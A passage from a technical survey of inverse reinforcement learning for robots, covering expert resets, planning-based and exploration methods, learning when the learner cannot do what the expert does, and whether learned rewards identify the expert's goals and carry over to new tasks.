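Another response is to make the learner pessimistic. CMIL, which Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several models and measures how much their predictions disagree. It subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the discriminator's reward, so the policy avoids states where the models are unreliable. Ren and colleagues see expert resets and hybrid training as a way to avoid this pessimism. However, their MuJoCo implementation trains several discriminators and uses the lowest score, which is mildly pessimistic.

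### SAILOR: searching while the robot acts

HyPER uses its model only during training. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, also use the model after training, to correct the robot's actions as it works. Their system, SAILOR, starts from a *diffusion policy*, a cloned policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It then learns a dynamics model, a discriminator that serves as the reward, and a value function, from a mixture of demonstrations and its own rollouts. Before each action, it does the following:

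1. The cloned policy proposes a plan for the next eight steps.
2. The planner generates 256 random corrections to this plan and predicts the outcome of each one in the model.
3. It scores each outcome by the discriminator's reward over the eight steps plus the estimated value of the final state.
4. It generates new corrections near the best ones, and repeats this for six iterations in total.
5. The robot takes the first action of the corrected plan, observes the result and plans again.

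SAILOR also searches locally, but around the learner's current plan. It does not use expert resets in either the real environment or the model. The search always begins at the robot's current state, which may be one the expert never visited, so the robot has a way to recover from its own mistakes. Because the robot replans after every action, a model error affects only a few steps before a new observation corrects it.

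The cloned policy alone collects roughly the first 20% of training interactions, so that the model is reasonably accurate before the search relies on it. Later, the program periodically relabels recent episodes with actions from the search and trains the cloned policy to imitate those actions. Results were worse when the relabeling, the initial phase or the expert data in the model's training was removed.

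Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, using between 1 and 100 demonstrations and 100,000 to 500,000 interactions per task. It beat a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations on every task and at every dataset size. On three of the tasks, they gave the diffusion policy up to 200 demonstrations, 5 to 10 times as many as SAILOR had. Its performance stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations and remained below SAILOR's. The diffusion policy needs no interactions, though, so cloning may still be the better choice when demonstrations are easy to collect and robot time is limited.

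A model-free IRL method that adjusts the diffusion policy directly also performed worse than SAILOR, even with five times as many interactions. This supports using a model, but SAILOR also had the advantage of searching before every action.

Searching harder against a learned reward can hurt performance if the planner finds outcomes that the discriminator scores highly by mistake. Jain and colleagues raised the number of corrections to eight times the number used in training and saw no drop in performance. The corrections stay close to a reasonable plan, which probably makes these overrated outcomes harder to reach.

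SAILOR's model compresses each image observation, together with what came before it, into a short list of numbers. The same kind of model could support expert resets from video demonstrations with recorded actions. A program would compress a demonstration up to the chosen step and start the model from the resulting numbers, without reconstructing positions and velocities.

### RECON: exploring where the policy can recover

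A cautious learner such as CMIL avoids states where its model is uncertain, so it collects little data there and the model stays uncertain. This becomes a problem when a gust of wind or a delayed motor command pushes the robot into one of those states. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RECON, which extends CMIL with a second policy, the explorer.

The main policy is trained as in CMIL, with a penalty for uncertainty. The explorer gets a bonus for uncertainty, multiplied by a score G between 0 and 1 that measures how well the main policy could recover. To compute G, the program runs the main policy in the model for five steps from the last state of an imagined explorer rollout. G is high if the discriminator's best score over the last three steps gets back to the main policy's usual level. If that level is 0.8, a best score of 0.9 gives G = 0.88, and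 a best score of 0.6 gives G = 0.02.

The explorer therefore looks for states that the model predicts poorly but from which the main policy can return to expert-like behaviour. It searches only near the expert's route, which takes much less exploration than searching the whole state space. In each 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 15 bursts of 10 steps, and the main policy acts for the other 350 steps. Only the main policy runs after training.

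RECON does not use explicit expert resets. Its imagined rollouts start from states in the replay data, and its real episodes start normally. Chen and colleagues compared it with CMIL on eight simulated tasks, with the same demonstrations and interactions and three seeds each. They also tested the finished policies with each action delayed by one or two steps, which neither method had met in training:

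| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed | RECON, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (return) | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker (return) | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Drawer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Faucet | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammer | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% |
| U-Maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| PointMaze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The gains on Walker, Faucet and PointMaze are large, but several of the other differences are small, and there is a lot of noise with three seeds. For example, RECON's success rate on the faucet was 70% under normal conditions and 85% with delayed actions, though a delay is unlikely to have made the task easier.

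Removing G while keeping a bonus for uncertainty hurt later performance, most clearly on Walker and PointMaze. This suggests that the benefit comes from exploring near the expert's route, not from exploration in general. G depends on the model and the discriminator, which are least reliable in the unfamiliar states where the explorer needs them. On PointMaze, Chen and colleagues found that predicted recoveries correlated strongly with real ones, but they leave better estimates far from the existing data to future work.

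## Choosing reset states when the learner cannot do what the expert does

Expert resets make most sense when the expert is realizable, because the learner can then act as the expert did in every state. When the expert's policy π_E lies outside the learner's policy class Π, the problem is *misspecified*. For example, a self-driving car may not understand the traffic officer's hand signals that a human driver follows, and a humanoid robot has different limbs from the person it copies. Even when someone records demonstrations by steering a robot of the same model, wear and manufacturing differences can prevent the learner's robot from reproducing them exactly.

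### Unreachable states and unfinishable tasks

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* describes two ways that expert resets can fail in this setting.

The learner may be unable to reach the expert's states. A humanoid that starts halfway through a backflip may learn to land it, but if its motors are too weak for the jump, it will never reach that point in a real episode.

The learner may also reach a state from which it cannot continue as the expert would. For example, a person inserting a peg into a hole relies partly on touch. A robot arm without a sense of touch can bring the peg close to the hole but may not be able to insert it, however often it practises from that position.

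Both problems occur in the maze if a block stops the robot, but not the expert, from entering the seventh cell of the expert's route. The robot's best alternative is a detour from the sixth cell that reaches the exit three steps later and scores 5 instead of 8. With expert resets, MMDP trains the robot to finish from the cells beyond the block, which it will never reach. When the robot tries turning into the detour at the sixth cell, none of the policies for later steps has been trained on the detour's cells. The robot probably wanders and scores 0, so the turn looks no better than walking into the block.

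### No efficient method works in general

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, prove that this difficulty has no general solution. Their learner knows the true reward, can query a simulator at any state, and can ask how much reward the expert would collect after any action in any state. For some misspecified problems, it still needs a number of simulator queries or expert queries proportional to |Π|, which can be exponential in H, to get within 1/4 of the best possible score.

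The proof uses a binary tree in which one state near the bottom has an action that earns 1. Every other state at that level leads to a random one of 2^H final states, each with its own correct action, which also earns 1. The expert can always choose the correct action, so it can earn 1 from any state higher in the tree. The value of every move in the upper tree under the expert is therefore 1, so querying these values doesn't help the learner decide where to go.

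Each policy in the learner's policy class Π is a fixed sequence of moves. One of them reaches the special state and scores 1, the same as the expert. The difficulty is finding it, because the learner has to either check candidates one at a time or learn the correct actions at an exponential number of final states. With H = 20, there can be about half a million candidates.

IRL is even harder because the learner doesn't know the reward and has only recordings of the expert. If the expert in this tree goes to the ordinary final states, each demonstration shows the correct action at only one of them. For the easier case where the expert is realizable and answers queries, Jia and colleagues point to an algorithm by Ross and Bagnell. The number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of |Π| and the squares of |A| and H.

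More demonstrations would not remove the obstacle. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* also presents STILE, an algorithm that needs only a modest number of demonstrations to pick the policy whose state visits match them best. But STILE must be given in advance the states each policy would visit, and it compares every pair of policies, which is about 500 billion pairs for a million policies. A practical method needs some further assumption about the problem.

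### Policy completeness error

The assumption that Espinosa Dice and colleagues propose concerns how much the learner's limitations cost. For a current policy π and a candidate reward f, let A_f(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s over π's usual behaviour. The *policy completeness error* is the best one-step improvement that any choice of actions could make at the reset states, minus the best that the learner's policies can make:

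ε_Π(π, f) = E[ max over a of A_f(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E[ A_f(s, a′) ]

Here, s comes from the reset distribution and a′ is the action that π′ takes in s. Since the rewards change during training, the theory uses the largest value over all π in Π and all f in F, written ε_Π. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε_Π lies between 0 and H.

Suppose a car cannot read a traffic officer's hand signals. The officer waves it on at half of the junctions and stops it at the other half, and the right choice is worth 10 more than the wrong one. Compared with always choosing wrongly, a driver who sees the signals gains 10 per junction. The car has to treat all the junctions alike, so it gains 5 on average, and the error is the difference, 5. If the right choice were worth only 1 more, the error would be 0.5, although the car would be just as bad at copying the driver.

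The error can therefore be small even when the expert is not realizable, and it is zero if the expert uses a control that the learner lacks but the learner has another control with the same effect. The error can also be large when the expert is realizable, because the best action under some candidate reward may be one that no policy in Π takes.

A designer cannot compute ε_Π for a neural network, because that would mean checking every policy against every reward. ε_Π is still useful for understanding which limitations matter.

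### GUITAR and its bound

GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets) is the dual form of MMDP, except that the designer can choose any reset states for PSDP, its backward inner loop. It returns the policy that does best on validation data. With unlimited demonstrations and resets to the expert's states, the average policy π̄ satisfies

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ H · ε_Π + H² · ε + H · √(ln|F| / N)

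where ε is PSDP's training error. The first two terms come from the performance difference lemma, which adds up the expert's advantages over the learner. The expert's action can be no better than the best available action. The advantage of the best action splits into a part that some policy in Π could achieve and a remainder of at most ε_Π. After training, PSDP leaves at most Hε of the achievable part at each step, and adding up H steps gives H²ε + Hε_Π.

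With H = 100, ε_Π = 0.05, ε = 0.001, 1,000 candidate rewards and 10,000 rounds, the three terms are 5, 10 and about 2.6. More practice from the reset states reduces the 10, and more outer rounds reduce the 2.6. The algorithm cannot reduce the 5, because it comes from the policy class, the environment and the rewards the learner might face.

The misspecification term is linear in H only if ε_Π stays constant as episodes get longer, and it may not. Suppose the learner has to choose wrongly at 1% of the expert's states:

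| Cost of each wrong choice | H · ε_Π at H = 100 | H · ε_Π at H = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, whatever the horizon | 5 | 10 |
| Half of the episode's reward, H/2 | 50 | 200 |

In the second row, ε_Π itself grows with H, so the term grows quadratically. At H = 200 the term equals the largest gap any policy could have, so the bound gives no information. Espinosa Dice and colleagues acknowledge that the term becomes quadratic in the worst case. To avoid this, they require ε_Π to stay below some constant, but the bound can be informative only if that constant is less than 1.

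The bound is also pessimistic because it compares the learner with the best action under each candidate reward, which may be far better than the expert's action. ε_Π can therefore include improvements that the learner doesn't need in order to match the expert. However, ε_Π measures choices at the reset states, not whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* notes this limitation and gives cliff-like tasks as the example.

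### Resets should cover what the learner can do

PSDP competes with any policy in Π whose states the reset distribution covers. If the expert's policy is in Π, expert resets cover the states of the best policy. Otherwise, the sensible target is π_R, the policy in Π with the smallest gap to the expert under the worst candidate reward. Because π_R is in Π, the learner can reach its states and continue from them as π_R would.

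In the blocked maze, π_R takes the detour. If the reset states include the detour's cells, PSDP can train backwards along it from the exit. By the time it trains the turn at the sixth cell, the later policies can already follow the rest of the detour. The robot then scores 5, which is 3 less than the expert, and no choice of reset states can reduce that gap.

Nobody knows π_R before training, so the resets have to approximate it with other recorded data, such as undirected play, clumsy demonstrations on the learner's own robot, or episodes from an older controller. The discriminator still trains only on the expert's data, so bad behaviour in the extra data affects where the learner starts but not its objective. A large set of mediocre recordings from the right robot may therefore provide better reset states than a few excellent ones from a different body.

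The paper gives a condition under which the extra data helps. Let n be the number of expert state-action pairs, m the number of extra pairs, and L the logarithm of |Π||F|/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Let c be the largest ratio of how often π_R visits a state to how often the policy behind the extra data visits it. The data improves the guarantee if

c · (1 + √(L / (n + m))) < 1 + √(L / n)

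Like the earlier coverage ratios, c is infinite if part of the route is missing from the data. Suppose L = 20 and there are 9,900 extra pairs. With 100 expert pairs, c has to be below about 1.39, so each of π_R's states must appear in the extra data at least 72% as often as π_R visits it. With 2,000 expert pairs, that minimum rises to about 95%.

Few real datasets would meet this condition, but it is only sufficient, because it compares two upper bounds. It also uses the same ε_Π on both sides, although changing the reset states changes ε_Π. In practice, the condition is useful for showing the direction of the effects. Extra data helps most when demonstrations are scarce and the data follows a route the learner could take. Adding more data cannot make up for missing that route.

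### Blocked mazes and altered robots

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* tests this advice on simulated robots. The comparison includes cloning from the expert data, cloning from the expert and extra data together, and three IRL methods that differ only in their starting states: MM (ordinary starts), FILTER (expert states) and GUITAR (states from the extra data). In the mazes, FILTER and GUITAR begin every training rollout with a reset (α = 1).

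| Task | What the learner cannot do | GUITAR's reset states | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, blocked | Take the expert's corridor | A policy that uses the other corridor | 10 |
| Ant maze, time limit | Get past the first half in 50 steps | The expert's policy, cut off at the limit | 5 |
| Ant and Humanoid, altered bodies | Move as the expert's body does | A policy trained in the altered body | 5 |

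In the blocked maze, a four-legged robot must get around a central wall. The expert goes through the top corridor and earns 1.0. A barrier closes that corridor to the learner, so its best option is the bottom corridor, which earns 0.9. The expert data and the extra data each contain 100,000 state-action pairs. GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve this maze in a run of about 1.25 million steps.

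This required restricting the discriminator's input to the robot's horizontal position, which increases towards the goal along either corridor. If the discriminator had also received the vertical position, it could have penalised the learner for using the bottom corridor. Anyone who expects the learner to take a different route from the expert therefore has to choose the discriminator's inputs as carefully as the reset states.

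FILTER may also have had a handicap unrelated to exploration. The expert's route passes through the place where the learner's maze has a barrier, so some of the recorded expert positions are inside a wall. Resetting the learner to those positions could produce unphysical behaviour.

With the time limit, GUITAR learned faster than FILTER over about 250,000 steps, but by a smaller margin than in the blocked maze. This result is easier to use because GUITAR's reset states required no new behaviour and came from running the expert's own policy for 50 steps. A designer who knows which part of a demonstration the learner cannot reach can get a similar reset distribution by deleting that part.

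For the third test, the expert used the standard Ant and Humanoid bodies, while the learner's bodies had different proportions and joint ranges. The size setting for the altered Ant's leg segments was 38% larger. The altered Humanoid's right thigh was 50% larger, and its left knee moved between −100° and 50° instead of between −160° and −2°. FILTER could not run because the expert's poses don't fit the learner's body. GUITAR learned faster than MM, and both cloned policies did poorly. This supports resets to reachable states over ordinary starts, but without FILTER, the test could not compare them with expert resets.

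In all three tests, the extra data came from a policy that was already about as good as the learner could be. For the blocked maze and the altered bodies, someone had to train that policy in the learner's environment first. A team with such a policy would have little need for IRL. The results are good evidence about which states to reset to, but weaker evidence that ordinary, mediocre data will supply those states.

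A separate experiment used worse data on tasks where the learner and expert had the same body. The expert data covered less than one episode, and the extra data came from the expert's policy, modified to act randomly 25% of the time on Ant and 5% on Hopper and Humanoid. The simulator allowed no resets, so a cloned policy moved the learner to its starting state. IRL improved where adding the extra data improved the cloned policy. On Humanoid, the cloned policy was poor and the modified starting states had no visible benefit.

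Reset states may not need to cover every state a good policy visits. On a larger ant maze without added misspecification, resetting only to states from recorded episodes shorter than 500 steps worked about as well as using the whole dataset, while resetting only to states from the longer episodes failed. This may be because the short episodes were concentrated nearer the goals, but no theory yet explains which subsets work.

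### Testing for unreachable reset states

Resetting to states the learner cannot reach can waste interactions and also lead it to a worse policy. Suppose two reset states look identical to a robot's camera, so the policy must act the same way in both, but the robot can reach only the second in real episodes. Going left earns 10 in the first state, going right earns 6 in the second, and all other choices earn 0. If training resets to each state equally often, left earns 5 on average and right earns 3, so training favours left, and in real episodes the robot earns 0 instead of 6. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a two-step example in which an unreachable reset state helps turn a tiny error by PSDP into a large loss, even though Π contains an optimal policy.

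The following test looks for such states, in increasing order of cost:

1. If the reset data includes actions the learner can execute, clone it and run the clone from the normal start. A good score means that the learner can follow the route. A poor one is inconclusive, because the clone may simply have had too little data.
2. Collect a few hundred episodes from the normal start, using the clone and several policies from different stages of training. For each reset state, find the distance to the nearest state in these episodes at a similar time step, after scaling each coordinate by its usual spread. Do the same for some held-out learner episodes. Flag any reset state that is farther away than 95% of the held-out states.
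3. Find the last unflagged state before each flagged stretch of a demonstration. Reset the learner there and train it briefly with a reward for getting close to the first flagged state.
4. Leave out the states that remain out of reach and train again with the same number of interactions. Compare the two policies only on episodes from the normal start.

The third step matters because a learner may have missed a state only because it has not explored enough. Early in training, almost every late state in a demonstration looks unreachable if judged by distance alone, and deleting those states would bring back the search that resets are meant to avoid. In the blocked maze, the second step would flag every cell from the seventh to the twelfth. The third step would show that the robot cannot get from the sixth cell to the seventh, which it could do almost at once in an open maze. The fourth step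 can show a large improvement only if the detour is already among the reset states.

Even if a state passes this test, the learner may still be unable to continue from it. To check, one can freeze the reward, reset to the state and train from there until the learner's score levels off, then compare that score with the expert's total reward over the same steps. If the peg still does not go in, the resets near the hole need to include states from another way of inserting it that the robot can manage.

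## What the learned reward does and does not tell about the expert

The guarantees for expert resets and hybrid training cover only the policy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the learned reward to train a different robot or explain the expert's choices.

### What the proofs cover

The theorem about expert-competitive policies bounds how far the learner can fall short of the expert under every reward in F, but it doesn't compare the expert with policies other than the learner's. In the four-leaf tree, the learner can match the expert perfectly even though the expert isn't optimal under any candidate reward. A new learner that trains on one of those rewards and searches widely enough will find a policy that scores higher than the expert and behaves differently.

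Standard IRL does guarantee something about the reward, provided F includes the zero reward. The assumptions that Swamy and colleagues and Ren and colleagues make about F imply that it does. The argument has two parts:

1. Over the N rounds, the learner scores at least as much as any fixed policy in Π would have, up to the policy player's regret.
2. The learner outscores the expert by at most the reward player's regret, because the reward player could have chosen the zero reward and made the gap zero.

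The expert is nearly optimal under the average of the N rewards, because no policy in Π beats it by more than the sum of the two per-round regrets.

With an expert-competitive inner loop, the first part holds for only one fixed policy, the expert's own, so the conclusion is only that the expert does not outperform itself. Expert resets avoid the search that would have shown whether another policy does better.

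Even the standard guarantee is weak, because the average reward may be almost constant, which makes every policy nearly optimal. Many implementations also keep only the latest discriminator rather than the average.

### The final discriminator

A discriminator learns from differences between the expert and the learner, and successful training removes those differences. Once the two visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, they score the same under every reward f in F, so every f, including zero, is an equally good choice for the reward player. The final reward then depends on earlier updates and on any penalty that keeps the network smooth.

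Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject GAIL's discriminator as a reward because, at the optimum, it gives every state and action a probability of 0.5 of coming from the expert. Strictly, the data determine this value only for the states and actions that the expert and learner visit. Elsewhere the output can be anything, and an untrained policy is likely to start in those regions.

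Their own algorithm, AIRL, builds the learner's action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) )

When the learner matches the expert and D is 0.5, f(s, a) must equal log π_E(a|s). So f still contains information, but more about the expert's habits than its goal. For example, if the expert goes straight at a fork 70% of the time and takes the detour otherwise, f is −0.36 for going straight and −1.20 for the detour, regardless of where the exit is.

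### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the result as a recipe. For each state and time step, pick any number V_t(s). For each action the expert never takes there, pick any penalty A_t(s, a) of zero or more, and set A to zero for the expert's own actions. Then the expert is optimal under

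r_t(s, a) = V_t(s) − E[ V_{t+1}(s′) ] − A_t(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and V is zero after the last step. Every reward that makes the expert optimal from every state has this form. V_t(s) turns out to be the total that the expert collects from s onwards, and A_t(s, a) is what a wrong action costs.

If there are four actions and the expert always takes the same one in a given state, the reward has four unknown numbers at each state and time step. The recipe also has four free numbers, one value and three penalties. So even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine any of these numbers, and only rules out negative penalties.

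Part of this freedom affects how hard the reward is to learn from. For any function Φ of the state, we can add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step and subtract the accumulated sum at the last step without changing any policy's total. If Φ is minus the distance to the exit, the robot gets an extra 1 for each step towards it, which makes the maze easy. Flipping the sign of Φ makes the maze hard, because the robot then loses 1 for each such step. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *EvIL* that the IRL game cannot favour the easy version, because the gap between expert and learner is the same in both.

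### The case for keeping an explicit reward

An explicit reward is attractive because it may carry over to new tasks. Sapora and colleagues illustrate this with a road network that has 1,000 junctions and four roads out of each. A cloned policy that covers every possible destination needs 4 million parameters. A reward that assigns a value to each road needs 4,000, and a planner can use it to reach any destination.

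Swamy et al. and Ren et al. use this argument against methods such as IQLearn, which store the reward inside a value function. A value depends on what happens after an action, so it reflects the environment's dynamics as well as the expert's aims. If the demonstrations come from cars with different wheel friction, the same aims produce different values, and the method may not recover a consistent reward. Ren et al. accept that the objection does not apply where the dynamics never change, as in language modelling.

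The objection also applies to many explicit rewards. A learned reward that favours the action "left" at a junction because left leads to the exit will send the robot the wrong way if someone swaps its left and right controls, while a reward for standing at the exit will still work. Fu and colleagues prove that only a reward that depends on the state alone can give the right policy under all dynamics. They also prove that such a reward equals the true one up to a constant under three conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, the environment's states are sufficiently connected, and the learned reward yields the same optimal policy as the true one in training. Expert-competitive training does not establish the third condition.

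Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On a simulated half-cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without the restriction. A designer may therefore have to choose between a better policy and a reward that transfers better. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds a similar conflict in the choice of learning algorithm. Soft Actor-Critic improved AIRL's imitation, but its bonus for randomness kept the reward from separating fully from the dynamics. FILTER and HyPE both use Soft Actor-Critic for locomotion.

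The experiments behind FILTER, HyPE and HyPER do not test whether the learned reward transfers. Swamy and colleagues write that FILTER inherits the transferability of IRL's reward, but they, like Ren and colleagues, measure only how well the policy performs after a given number of interactions. Both sets of locomotion experiments included random actions during training, which made imitation harder but did not test whether the reward works elsewhere. Neither group froze a reward and trained a new policy on it. The argument for transfer relies on older systems, many of which fully optimized a policy for each reward in the inner loop.

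### Methods that aim at the reward itself

Zhao and colleagues estimate the whole mapping from V and A to rewards, rather than choosing one of the possible rewards. Each choice of V and A then gives an estimated reward r̂ close to the exact reward r for the same V and A. To compare the two, they measure how much a policy's expected total future reward differs between r̂ and r. They average this difference over the states the policy visits at each time step, and take the largest average.

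A small difference does not make r̂ safe to plan with. If the only error in r̂ is a high reward in a dead end that the policy never enters, the difference is zero, but a planner that uses r̂ will head for the dead end. Zhao and colleagues therefore lower r̂ wherever data are scarce, so that with high probability it never exceeds r. If the difference is also at most ε for an optimal policy, then any policy that is optimal under r̂ has an expected return under r at most ε below the optimum.

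This is a guarantee about rewards, but it requires a lot of data and a finite set of states. With expert demonstrations alone, the number of episodes grows as H³|S|²/ε² in the worst case. For a maze with 50 cells, H = 20 and ε = 1, that is 20 million demonstrations before constants and logarithms. To make r̂ accurate for every policy, the learner must explore the whole environment and get feedback about the expert's actions wherever it goes, which brings back global exploration. The guarantee extends to a new environment only if that environment is similar enough to the old one. The method also does not identify which V and A are the expert's.

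Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption that any demonstrator is optimal. Their method requires a stated limit on how far each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible score. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set, but if a limit is too strict, the set may exclude the true reward.

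The error is the largest amount by which the truly optimal policy falls short under any reward that the demonstrations have not ruled out. This error can provably be small even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators' different mistakes rule out enough wrong rewards. In a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the chosen reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of MaxEnt IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

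However, a constant reward has zero error by this measure, and it always stays in the set. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy. They also tested a language model on arithmetic with tools. With five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, whereas a constant reward would get 50%.

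The same limits apply to inferring people's values from their behaviour. A system can copy a person closely while using a reward that matches the person's aims only in the situations it has seen. More recordings of those situations will not correct the reward, so the system needs other evidence, such as what the person does under different constraints, where they tend to make mistakes, or what they say they want.

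### Retraining a new policy on the frozen reward

The direct way to test a reward is to freeze it and train a new policy on it. Sapora and colleagues did this with rewards from a GAIL-style algorithm, in the same simulated environments where those rewards were learned. On Ant, the new policy ended with a negative score. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policies stopped improving before they reached the expert's level.

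A new policy starts out clumsy, and the final discriminator may not have been trained on such behaviour for a long time. Sapora and colleagues therefore trained the discriminators on episodes from all past policies, averaged five of them, and occasionally restarted the policy from random weights during IRL. They call these restarts policy resets, but they are unrelated to expert resets. New policies then did much better, although they learned slowly on Walker and Ant. To speed up learning, they searched for a good Φ over 300 generations of 64 candidates. This took 19,200 shortened training runs, which is practical only in a simulator.

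They did not use expert resets, so the effect of resets on the reward remains untested. Resets might make it worse, since a learner that improves sooner gives the discriminator fewer examples of failure. A team that wants to reuse a reward from FILTER or HyPE can check it as follows:

1. Freeze the reward, including any scaling of its inputs.
2. Train several new policies from random weights and ordinary starts. Leave out expert resets, expert replay and cloning, because they supply information about the expert that the reward should contain.
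3. With the same budget, train one policy on the true reward, or on another measure of success, and one on a constant reward. The first shows whether the task is learnable within the budget. The second can do surprisingly well if a fall ends the episode, because staying upright collects more reward.
4. Compare the new policies with the expert, both under the frozen reward and on the real task.

| Score under the frozen reward | Real task | Likely explanation |
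|---|---|---|
| Above the expert | Worse than the expert | The expert is not optimal under this reward |
| Same as the expert | Worse than the expert | The reward cannot tell the expert from worse behaviour |
| Below the expert | Worse than the expert | The search failed, and the reward may still be sound |
| Same as the expert | As good as the expert | The reward works in this environment |

The second candidate reward in the maze, f₂, belongs in the second row because a robot can match the expert's score under it without reaching the exit. In the third case, a further run with expert resets can show whether exploration was the obstacle.

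A reward that passes should then train new policies in changed dynamics. Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated ant. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and the old GAIL policy scored −59. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a similar ant and a maze with a moved wall, and reported scores close to the expert's in all five trials. Sapora and colleagues changed the lengths of the robots' limbs, and their full method beat both cloning and the reward without Φ.

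Another experiment replaced 5% of actions with random ones, but that is a milder test because the expert's usual behaviour still mostly works. The change should make the old behaviour fail, as moving a wall does, because otherwise a reward that only encodes the expert's old route can pass.
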